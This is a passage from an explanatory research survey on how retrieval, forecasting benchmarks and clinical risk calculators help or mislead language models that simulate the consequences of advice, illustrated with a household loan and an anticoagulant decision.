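Retrieval helped unevenly. Agents trained with it completed 6.40% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 6.28% for agents trained without it, a difference of one task. On AndroidWorld, agents trained with retrieval completed 12.9% of 116 tasks (15), compared with 8.6% (10) for those trained without it. Human raters judged the screens and transitions reasonable in 95% of simulated web sessions with retrieval and 88% without, but the two figures were nearly the same for phone sessions. The raters judged whether the screens made sense, so they would have accepted a believable screen that differed from the real one.

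In one of the paper's failure cases, a retrieved record misled the simulator. When an agent searched for "Byte Blaze", the simulator copied the search results from the retrieved example, which listed unrelated projects. Without retrieval, the simulator made a different mistake. After a click on a link to all forums, it filled the new page with deep learning forums because the previous page had been about deep learning.

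A more direct measure of accuracy comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. Their simulator, WorldEvolver, predicts the next observation in two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), and the score is how often the prediction matches the real text exactly. WorldEvolver starts with no records and stores every transition as it happens. Before each prediction it retrieves the five past transitions whose actions share the most words with the current one. It measures the overlap as

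sim(a, b) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of words in the two actions.

WorldEvolver also keeps general rules. When a prediction is wrong, a language model compares it with the real observation and writes a rule that would have prevented the error. The rule gains or loses weight as later observations support or contradict it, and it stays in use only while its weight is above zero. Removing each kind of memory in turn gave these exact-match rates, in percent.

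| What the simulator could use | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Rules only | 7.5 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Past transitions only | 47.2 | 34.7 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Both | 52.9 | 51.6 | 56.4 | 62.0 |

Exact matching exaggerates the gain, because it counts a correct prediction in different words as wrong, and past transitions show the simulator how the environment phrases things. When scored on similarity in meaning, Gemma-4-31B's predictions on ALFWorld improved only from 69.9 to 81.4 out of 100, though this is still a clear gain in accuracy. The search key also mattered. An earlier method that matched on the whole description of the situation as well as the action reached 34.3% in the third column, perhaps because long, repetitive descriptions obscured the action.

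*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that simulate text environments, describes a trade-off between full procedures and distilled rules. Full procedures, such as tutorials or recorded steps, are concrete and detailed, but they mislead when the present case departs from them, as the search for "Byte Blaze" did. A distilled rule, such as needing to hold a knife before slicing, covers more cases, but its quality depends on the model that wrote it. WorldEvolver's results favour concrete records for predicting the next observation, with rules as a useful supplement on ScienceWorld. However, these environments are highly repetitive, which suits retrieval of past cases. The survey also notes that both approaches require relevant past experience, so neither helps much in a new environment.

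More accurate predictions did not bring comparable gains in completed tasks. With Gemma-4-26B, WorldEvolver raised success rates in all four combinations of environment and agent, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it raised them in two and lowered them in two. Zhang and colleagues computed a confidence score from the probabilities the simulator assigned to the words it generated. In every setting they tried, hiding predictions that scored below a threshold gave the agent higher success rates than showing it all of them.

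Part of the reason is that an agent sees the real outcome after each action and can recover from a bad forecast. When Zhang and colleagues erased the memory before each new sequence of actions, exact matches on ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. Erasing it before each task lowered the success rate by only about one point. A judge of financial advice doesn't see the real outcome before giving its verdict, so its forecasting errors should matter more.

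Manuals and past transitions don't solve the problem of hidden state. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) constructs pairs of cases with the same visible screen and action but different underlying software states, and the difference affects what happens next. For example, a manual explains what the paste command does, but the result depends on the contents of the clipboard, which the screen usually doesn't show. The simulator needs access to the clipboard to predict the result. Similarly, the household's loan agreement gives the rate and the fee, but an unmentioned second debt could change the outcome without changing anything the judge can read.

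## Does retrieved news help a model predict real events?

Researchers can check a prediction about a click in software almost at once. Outside software, the nearest equivalent is a forecasting question, which asks whether something will happen by a fixed date, such as whether a central bank will raise its interest rate in September. Researchers can have a model answer with and without news articles, then compare both answers with what happened.

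Many of these questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies that traders put the probability at roughly 30%. Researchers can therefore compare a model's forecasts with those of human traders.

### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average over all questions of

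(f − y)²

where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of two days, and it rains on only one of them. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which average 0.34. Saying 50% on both days would have scored 0.25.

If the true probability of an event is p, the expected score is

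p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when f = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on any set, but if only 15% of the answers turn out to be yes, always answering 15% scores 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.127. A model that scores 0.20 would be better than always answering 50% on a set with as many yes as no answers, but worse than always answering 15% on a set with 15% yes answers.

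### Keeping the answer out of the evidence

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved. The model must then see only what someone could have read at the time, because an article written after the event could reveal the answer. The common safeguard is date-restricted search, in which researchers request only pages published before a cutoff.

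El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested search engines' date filters on 393 resolved questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71% of the questions, Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

The leaks had four causes. Some sites had updated old pages, such as a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Other sites showed current headlines beside an old article. Some pages gave a wrong date for their last update. Finally, some pages leaked the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answers the question of whether there was one by 2024.

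Search rankings can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The results prominently featured articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special link with the region until the 2023 attack.

Leaks like these can account for all of the apparent gain from retrieval. El Lahib and colleagues had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answer 93 yes/no questions using different sets of retrieved pages. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without retrieval, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The same model had rated the pages for leakage, though its ratings mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

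In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) kept outcomes from leaking into search results by recording the results every two days while 150 market questions were still open. They repeated some of the searches after the questions had settled. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 (lower is better) on results recorded live from the search service Tavily, but 0.137 on Tavily's later, date-filtered results. It scored 0.080 on filtered results from another service, Exa, because they practically revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. An alternative to live recording is a frozen archive, a stored copy of articles or posts that doesn't change after collection.

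### Studies in which retrieval helped

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions. It compared their forecasts from memory with their forecasts after up to three rounds of searching a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. The models could read only posts written before a cutoff, usually about three weeks before the market closed, and they couldn't get around it because the database checked each post's date. Retrieval lowered the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Results for five of them are below.

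| Model | Brier, memory only | Brier, with retrieval | Accuracy, memory only | Accuracy, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 | 55.8% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | 58.7% | 51.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B got more questions wrong with retrieval, but it was less confident when wrong, so its Brier score still improved. The exception was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose reasoning may have been so long that it crowded out the evidence.

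The choice of questions favoured retrieval. Ye, Dineen and colleagues had a language model check how well the archive supported the outcome that occurred, and kept only questions with strong evidence. They also balanced the answers, with 106 yes and 110 no, although 83% of the markets they started from had resolved as no. The results therefore measure how well models use evidence when it exists, and are optimistic for a typical question.

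*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 larger and more recent models on 230 Polymarket events from the spring of 2026. Each model forecast the same event on several dates. It had a Python interpreter and could search and read a collection of 18.8 million news articles, limited to those published by the forecast date. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score here is the sum of squared errors over all outcomes. A 50% forecast on a yes/no question therefore scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

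| Forecaster | Brier, no tools | Brier, with tools | Accuracy, no tools | Accuracy, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 40.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | – | 22.9% | – |
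| Market price | 0.498 | – | 64.5% | – |

Tools improved both measures for all 12 models, and the timing suggests that much of the gain came from news. With tools, the average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed near 0.77. Forecasts also improved most over periods when a lot of new evidence appeared. However, Ye, Wang and colleagues excluded events that the archive covered poorly, and the market was still more accurate than every model.

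Tao and colleagues found a smaller gain in their live recordings. Without evidence, the four models they compared scored between 0.258 and 0.300 (lower is better), which is worse than always answering 50%. With evidence, the models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two of them. The market scored 0.176.

### When more news makes forecasts worse

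Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, got a different result with two small models and 500 resolved questions. Their system searched 17.4 million news articles and applied the cutoff to the date a crawler collected each article. A language model rated the articles for relevance and summarised the highest-rated ones. The final forecast was the median of the forecaster's five answers.

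The table includes AUC, a measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecaster | Brier | Average forecast | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 0.159 | 0.33 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 0.250 | 0.49 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news and calibrated prompt | 0.184 | 0.39 | 0.744 |
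| Hermes-3-8B, no retrieval | 0.192 | 0.42 | 0.719 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 0.226 | 0.48 | 0.750 |
| Always the base rate | 0.127 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Market price | 0.074 | – | – |

News made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it also raised their forecasts for both kinds of event. Only 15% of the events happened, and the forecasts were already too high before the models read any news.

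An average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so we can calculate the size of this effect. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B's average error was 0.33 − 0.15 = 0.18, which contributes 0.032 to its Brier score. With news, the average error was 0.34, which contributes 0.116. This increase of about 0.083 accounts for nearly all of the 0.091 by which the score worsened. By the same calculation, the change in average error accounts for all of the worsening in Hermes-3-8B's score.

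Forecasts averaged 0.20 when no article passed the relevance filter and 0.46 when three to five did. Part of this difference may be justified, since events that nobody writes about are often unlikely. But when Lu and Zhang added five balanced, machine-written articles on each topic, the average forecast still rose by 0.04 with the ordinary prompt and 0.07 with the calibrated one, plausibly because an article about a possible event makes it seem more likely, and few people write articles about an event not happening.

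The version of the system with the calibrated prompt, which told the model to consider base rates and discount speculation, also kept fewer articles. This version recovered nearly three quarters of the loss. The ordinary system improved from 0.250 to 0.222 when it made a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. Both results were still worse than the model's score without news, and that score was worse than always answering 15%. Lu and Zhang also showed that anyone able to publish fabricated articles can shift these forecasts.

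### How news misleads a model

Karkar and Chopra (2026) looked at individual mistakes in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They gave four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, with and without ten news snippets per question. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models, with 25 questions per topic.

| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
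| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

The paper's Brier scores are less reliable. It reports 88% accuracy for GPT-4.1 on geopolitics but a Brier score of 0.40. A model with that accuracy can't score worse than 0.34 if its probabilities match its answers. In some cases, the scoring probably treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of "yes".

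Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned correct answers into wrong ones. The first is rumour anchoring, in which a model treats speculation as a decision. Without news, a model predicted with 85% confidence that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, citing precedent and the difficulty of making policy. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it predicted that they would.

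A model with recency bias gives the latest reports too much weight compared with longer-run patterns. One model was asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, it answered no, because the index was meeting resistance near 6,000 and few trading days remained. Headlines about record highs changed its answer to yes.

Definition drift changes how the model interprets the question. One model first interpreted "Will MATS applications open in March?" correctly, as a question about an academic programme. But most of the retrieved articles were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the show instead. The search caused this error, so weighing the articles more carefully would not have fixed it unless the model had also detected that they were about the wrong MATS.

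Ye, Dineen and colleagues found a similar difference between topics. Retrieval corrected more answers than it made wrong on sports and awards, which people on Reddit discuss in concrete detail. It hurt accuracy most on entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without retrieval usually predicted that the song wouldn't. Models with retrieval found fans' enthusiasm from before the release and treated it as evidence that the song would.

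Forecasts can suffer more from facts the search misses than from facts the model misjudges. Tao and colleagues asked a language model, which knew the outcomes, to examine the forecasts that trailed the market by the most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public facts the search had not found as to facts the models had misjudged. In one misjudged case, the question was whether the Panama Canal would handle more than 225 ships in a week. The models read that it could handle at most 226, so only a week at the limit would have been enough. Three models still put the probability between 43% and 60%, compared with 6% in the market.

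### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the share of events that happened. News raised Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast from 0.33 to 0.49, which hurt its accuracy because only 15% of the events happened. If half had happened, the same shift would have brought the average closer to the actual rate and, all else equal, improved the Brier score by about 0.03. This may explain some of the gain on the balanced questions in *HINDCAST*.

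The form of the question also matters, because a simple rule such as "most things don't happen" works well on yes/no questions but doesn't help to name a winner among several candidates. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used questions with no list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They report large improvements from retrieval, even though the retrieved articles were published at least a month before each question resolved.

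Researchers have trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer that benefit from news, so the size of the models in *The Corroboration Illusion* only partly explains its results. Capability probably does matter, though. In Karkar and Chopra's experiment, GPT-5 was the only one of the four models to become more accurate overall with news. It went from 94 to 99 correct answers out of 150 and didn't get worse on any topic. That is a small difference, but all 12 of the more recent models in *Forecast-Dojo* also improved.

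The retrieval system is another cause. Lu and Zhang's forecaster received summaries from a single round of searching, whereas the agents in *HINDCAST* and *Forecast-Dojo* could read what they found and search again. Tao and colleagues measured the effect of the search service directly by giving Gemini 3.8 Flash evidence from four different services. Its score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255, a wider spread than they found between the four models using the same service.

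These results suggest that news helps current models when the archive covers the event and the model can search more than once. The benefit is less certain for questions chosen without checking whether the archive covers them, which is the more realistic case for a consequence judge.

### What forecasting questions leave out

Forecasting questions mostly concern public events, and researchers remove the personal ones. Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions and kept 392, partly by discarding questions such as whether the person asking would receive a certain payment. Journalists don't write about whether one household will keep up its loan payments, so a search can at most find evidence about other households, which the judge then has to apply to this one.

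The questions also don't depend on anything the forecaster does. *FutureSim*, by Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), replays three months of news to software agents. They count this independence as an advantage because the agents' actions can't change events, so nobody has to simulate a world in which things went differently. A consequence judge does have to simulate such a world. To evaluate the advice to take a loan, it needs to predict what happens if the household takes the loan and what happens if it doesn't, and only one of those will occur. A forecaster could score well on public events and still be poor at estimating the difference between those two outcomes.

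The format of the prediction may also affect accuracy, which matters for consequence simulators because they often write stories. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same articles and asked for either a probability or a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 with the direct request and 0.199 with the script (lower is better), and most of the other models also did worse with the script. The script prompt said that the forecasters were never wrong, which may have encouraged overconfidence, so this is only suggestive evidence about simulated outcomes in general.

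News may bias one of the judge's two predictions more than the other, because there may be many articles about people who consolidate their debts and few about people who keep paying their cards. The errors would cancel in the comparison if news made both predictions too optimistic by the same amount. For the household, the loan saves $14,300 − $22,000q on average, where q is the probability that the household runs its cards back up to $20,000. Suppose the judge estimates q at 55% before it searches, and articles about borrowers who fell back into debt raise that estimate by 16 percentage points, as much as news raised Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast. The expected saving of about $2,200 becomes an expected loss of about $1,300, and the judge rejects the loan.

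## How much do clinical calculators add?

For some common risks, medical researchers have followed large groups of patients, recorded outcomes such as stroke or death, and fitted a formula that estimates one person's risk from their details. A clinical calculator is a program that applies such a formula, or a simpler one that calculates a quantity such as kidney function from a blood test. Clinical calculators are probably the domain models that researchers have tested most thoroughly in combination with language models.

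*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, distinguishes two types of clinical calculator. An equation-based calculator puts measurements into a formula and returns a number, date or duration, such as a baby's due date. A rule-based calculator adds up points for the criteria a patient meets.

### A stroke score

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots and strokes. She takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely. She asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking it because she bruises easily, and it tells her she can, since she feels well. To judge this advice, a consequence simulator needs an estimate of her stroke risk. Doctors commonly estimate this risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, a rule-based calculator for people with atrial fibrillation.

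| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 |
| Vascular disease | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 |

Her notes mention hypertension and diabetes. With a point for her age and another for her sex, she scores 4. But if she also had a stroke six years ago, recorded only in an old hospital letter that the model overlooks, her score should be 6. The calculator adds the points correctly in both cases, and the 4 doesn't look wrong.

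Using a clinical calculator takes five steps: choosing the right one, reading the inputs from the patient's notes, converting units if needed, computing the result and interpreting it. A program takes over only the computing. If a model got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Perfect computing would raise that to 66% (0.9⁴). Real calculators can help more, because a model without one also has to remember the formula.

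### Accuracy with and without calculators

Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, tested ChatGPT on 48 kinds of medical calculation and found it wrong in about a third of 212 trials. They then ran 10,000 more trials to compare three ways to help models with these calculations: retrieved documents, a code interpreter, and OpenMedCalc, a set of programs each built for a specific calculation. OpenMedCalc helped most, cutting the share of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for models based on LLaMa and from 64% to 4.8% for models based on GPT.

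The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* concludes from this result that validated tools should do the computing while language models choose the tools and explain the results. The team's summary for general readers, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, reports over 95% accuracy with OpenMedCalc, but only the GPT-based models reached that level. Without tools, those models were also wrong nearly twice as often as ChatGPT had been in the first experiment, so the size of the gain depends on the questions and the set-up.

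Task-specific programs have an advantage because they supply the formula and do the arithmetic. With retrieval alone, the model still has to do the arithmetic, and with a code interpreter alone, it has to remember the formula. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured the contributions of retrieval and code separately in its system, MedRaC, which retrieves a formula and then has the model write Python code to apply it. MedRaC was right on 64.7% of cases, compared with 53.1% without the code and 25.6% without retrieval. Retrieval made more difference because the model used a wrong formula in more than half of the cases without it and in 7% with it.

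The benefit of code is harder to measure because the results depended on which language model graded each step. With DeepSeek-R1 as the grader, code raised arithmetic accuracy from 76.5% to 97.8%, counting only cases where the earlier steps were right. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, code raised it only from 96.4% to 99.0%.

Wang and colleagues found that the scoring of *MedCalc-Bench*, a dataset of patient notes covering 55 calculators, missed many errors. They discarded 108 of the 1,048 cases because their reference answers were faulty, including all those for a blood-clot score that wrongly gave every woman an extra point. They then required the formula, inputs, arithmetic and final answer all to be correct. By this standard, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

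One of their examples shows how a wrong formula can pass. A patient had a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, and the model had to correct the sodium for the high glucose. The right calculation is

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

but the model computed

127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

The original scoring accepted any answer within 5% of the right one, so this one counted as correct.

*AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could build the calculators as well as use them. GPT-3.5 screened about 340,000 article abstracts for new risk scores, and GPT-4 turned the promising ones into programs and checked them, which left 2,164 calculators. People who checked a sample of 100 found the computing logic correct in 87.6% of their assessments. GPT-4 correctly answered 87.7% of the 350 multiple-choice questions in the RiskQA test with these calculators,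 and 40.9% without them.

This gap, which Jin and colleagues first reported in 2024, probably overstates the benefit today. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and wrote the questions from calculators in their own collection that annotators had already confirmed as correct. The comparison shows that a 2023 model couldn't recall obscure scoring rules but could apply them when they were provided. This is still useful to know because newer models also don't remember every published score.

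*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) argues that the original benchmark mostly tests this kind of recall, along with decimal arithmetic. The best model that answered directly scored 34.8% on a corrected version, and specialised systems scored between 61% and 74%. The paper proposes letting models look up the formula and use a calculator, as a doctor would. That test is more relevant to a consequence judge, because the judge doesn't need to work from memory.

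### Reading the patient's notes

Once a model has the formula and a program to apply it, most of its remaining errors come from the inputs. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes Llama-3.1-8B made on their 940 cases, and an answer could contain several kinds of mistake.

| Type of error | No tools | Code only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
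| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Missing input | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Finding misinterpreted | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

With both tools, formula and arithmetic errors fell by around 80%, but wrong values fell by only 21% and misinterpreted findings by 27%. A typical misinterpretation is treating "trace ascites", a small build-up of fluid in the abdomen, as no ascites. The classifier agreed with human experts about three quarters of the time on both kinds of error, so the counts are approximate, but the difference between the two groups is too large for the classifier's mistakes to explain.

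Rule-based scores depend heavily on this kind of interpretation, and MedRaC helped less with them. GPT-4o got 51.0% of the rule-based cases right with MedRaC and 62.2% when its prompt instead included one worked example for the same calculator. The example showed how to turn a patient's notes into points, which a scoring rule alone doesn't explain.

In *MeNTi*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with a different system. Physicians chose the appropriate calculator for each of 100 real cases and recorded the correct result. The system, also called MeNTi, could use 44 calculators and 237 unit-conversion programs. For example, if a calculator needed cholesterol in mg/dL and the notes gave 8.3 mmol/L, MeNTi found a conversion program, ran it and passed the result (about 321) to the calculator. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

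| Step | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with MeNTi |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right calculator | 86% | 86% |
| Filled in the inputs correctly | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Got inputs that needed unit conversion right | 22.4% | 69.4% |
| Final result correct | 22% | 49% |

Conversion programs fixed most of the unit errors, and the share of correct final results more than doubled. Half of the results were still wrong, although the model usually had the right calculator.

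When Zhu, Wei and colleagues accepted results within 2.5 points of the correct one instead of 0.5, MeNTi's accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. They take this to mean that the results are still useful as a reference. That may be true for a score that runs to 100, but on CHA₂DS₂-VASc a two-point error is equivalent to overlooking a stroke. In one of their cases, the model mistook a patient's rheumatic heart disease for congestive heart failure, which added a point to the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score.

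Real notes also leave out information. Jin and colleagues ran AgentMD on 698 notes from an emergency department, and physicians reviewed the five highest-risk patients for each of 16 calculators. The physicians judged 80.6% of these patients eligible for the calculator. Among those who were at least partly eligible, they rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and 28.5% partly correct. One calculator for chest pain and one for neck injuries did worst because the model made wrong assumptions about information missing from the notes.

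AgentMD's instructions offer a better way to handle a missing value by computing the score for both the best and the worst case. If the woman's notes didn't cover her earlier illnesses and nothing else was in doubt, a judge could report a score between 4 and 6. But this only works if the model detects that something is missing. If the notes list her other conditions and omit the stroke, nothing would prompt the model to compute a range.

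### Choosing calculators from a vague request

In most of these tests, the question named the calculator or came from a small set. The woman asking about her bruises doesn't name a calculator, and the judge needs at least two, one for stroke and one for bleeding. Two benchmarks from 2026 test cases like hers.

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 tasks written as loosely worded clinical requests. A model had to identify the calculators it needed, query a database of patient records for the inputs, and compute the results. It could search the web for scoring rules and run Python, but it had no ready-made calculators. The researchers tested 23 models, and the table shows four of them and CalcMate, a model that they trained. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last two are averages per task.

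| Model | Right calculators chosen | Right patient data found | Correct results | Python runs | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 3.93 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 53.1 | 26.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 55.5 | 26.5 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.9 | 50.1 | 15.6 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7 | 75.3 | 20.1 | 8.21 | 8.49 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ran code often but searched the web about once every twelve tasks, so it applied scoring rules almost entirely from memory. GPT-5 hardly used either tool. Access to tools is therefore weak evidence that a judge is well grounded, unless someone also checks that it uses them.

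Using tools more often wasn't enough either. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained CalcMate to look up each calculator. It searched more than eight times per task, yet only a fifth of its results were correct. The training did help, raising the share of correct results from 3.1% to 15.0% for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version. But a correct result requires choosing the right calculator, having complete data and applying the rule correctly, and failures at each stage add up.

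*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the model with programs for the calculators, so it is a fairer test of what validated formulas contribute. It has 2,268 cases covering 77 calculators. In some cases the question names one calculator. In others the model must infer several from a clinical goal, such as assessing a patient's stroke and bleeding risk to guide anticoagulant treatment. A third group has nested calculators, where one score is an input to another. The table gives results for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with the paper's own system. The score for choosing calculators combines the share of needed calculators that the model found with the share of its choices that were needed.

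| Type of case | Choice of calculators | Inputs correct | Final score correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named calculator | 99.6 | 53.6 | 80.2 |
| Several calculators, vague request | 60.0 | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| Nested calculators | 87.2 | 88.5 | 75.8 |

With a named calculator, the final score was right more often than the inputs, probably because some input errors don't change the score. For example, the woman's score is the same whether her age is recorded as 70 or 72. Accuracy fell as the number of inputs rose, from 68.9% for calculators with up to three inputs to 54.0% for those with four to seven, which include CHA₂DS₂-VASc, and 42.8% for those with more.

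Zhao and colleagues also ran MedRaC on their cases, and the results show how much a system can depend on being told which calculator to use. With gpt-oss-120b, MedRaC's accuracy fell from 75.4% when requests named the calculator to 13.7% when they were vague, because its search could no longer find the right formulas. On the nested cases, the search found none of the right formulas.

In the cases with several calculators, about 79% of the errors (883 of 1,120) came from failing to find a calculator, choosing the wrong one or choosing too many. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute most of the difficulty in these cases to reading the inputs and running the calculations. When the calculator was named, nearly all of the errors (929 of 936) were in the inputs. These counts deserve some caution, because the paper describes a manual review of only 50 cases, and a reviewer could not have found over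 2,000 errors in them.

The reference answers for these cases may also exaggerate the selection errors. Zhao and colleagues built most of the answers by grouping *MedCalc-Bench* questions that happened to share a patient. A model that chose another clinically sensible calculator would lose marks because the benchmark had no question about it for that patient.

Before running a calculator, their system checks that every required value is present, has the right type and unit, and is one of the permitted options. It then compares the values with the patient's notes. Without these checks, the share of correct final scores on nested cases dropped from 75.8% to 64.5%. But the first checks can't catch the woman's missing stroke, because "no earlier stroke" is a complete and permitted answer. The comparison can catch it if the notes include the old letter.

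### Why a risk score is not a predicted consequence

These benchmarks all mark an answer correct when it matches the calculator's expected output or an interpretation of that output. None of them compares the prediction with what later happened to the patient, which is the test a consequence judge needs.

In one experiment, Jin and colleagues compared their system, AgentMD, with real outcomes using 9,822 hospital admission notes. For each of 604 calculators, they ranked the eligible patients by risk and used AUC to measure how well the ranking predicted death in hospital. AgentMD did better than GPT-4 without calculators for only 113 of them, or about 19%. The ranking used scores for urgency, severity and confidence that the language model assigned after seeing the calculator's results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the calculators. Many of the calculators also predicted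 something other than death in hospital, and a validated formula doesn't automatically improve a forecast of a different outcome.

The calculator has a more basic problem even when it predicts the right outcome. A risk score describes how often something happened to past patients with the same score, given the care they received. But the woman's question, like the household's loan, requires comparing two futures, one with the drug and one without.

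Suppose that p is the yearly risk of stroke among past patients with her score, that a fraction t of them took an anticoagulant, and that the drug prevents a fraction r of strokes in those who take it. If the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, then

p = p₀(1 − t·r), so p₀ = p / (1 − t·r)

where p₀ is the risk without the drug. The risk with it is p₁ = p₀(1 − r). The calculator supplies only p. The fraction t comes from the original study, and r has to come from trials of the drug. The next table uses invented figures, with t = 30%, r = 60%, and a past risk of 5% for a score of 4 and 10% for a score of 6.

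| | Score of 4 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in past patients (p) | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Risk if she stops (p₀) | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Risk if she continues (p₁) | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Extra strokes per 100 patients a year if they stop | 3.7 | 7.3 |

The judge must also weigh the bleeding that the drug causes. If it causes one extra serious bleed per 100 patients a year, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke, stopping the drug is bad advice at either score. If she is frail and the drug causes five extra bleeds, stopping looks slightly better at a score of 4 and clearly worse at 6, so overlooking the stroke reverses the verdict. A bleeding score wouldn't give the number of extra bleeds directly, because it estimates how often similar patients bleed, and some of them would have bled without the drug.

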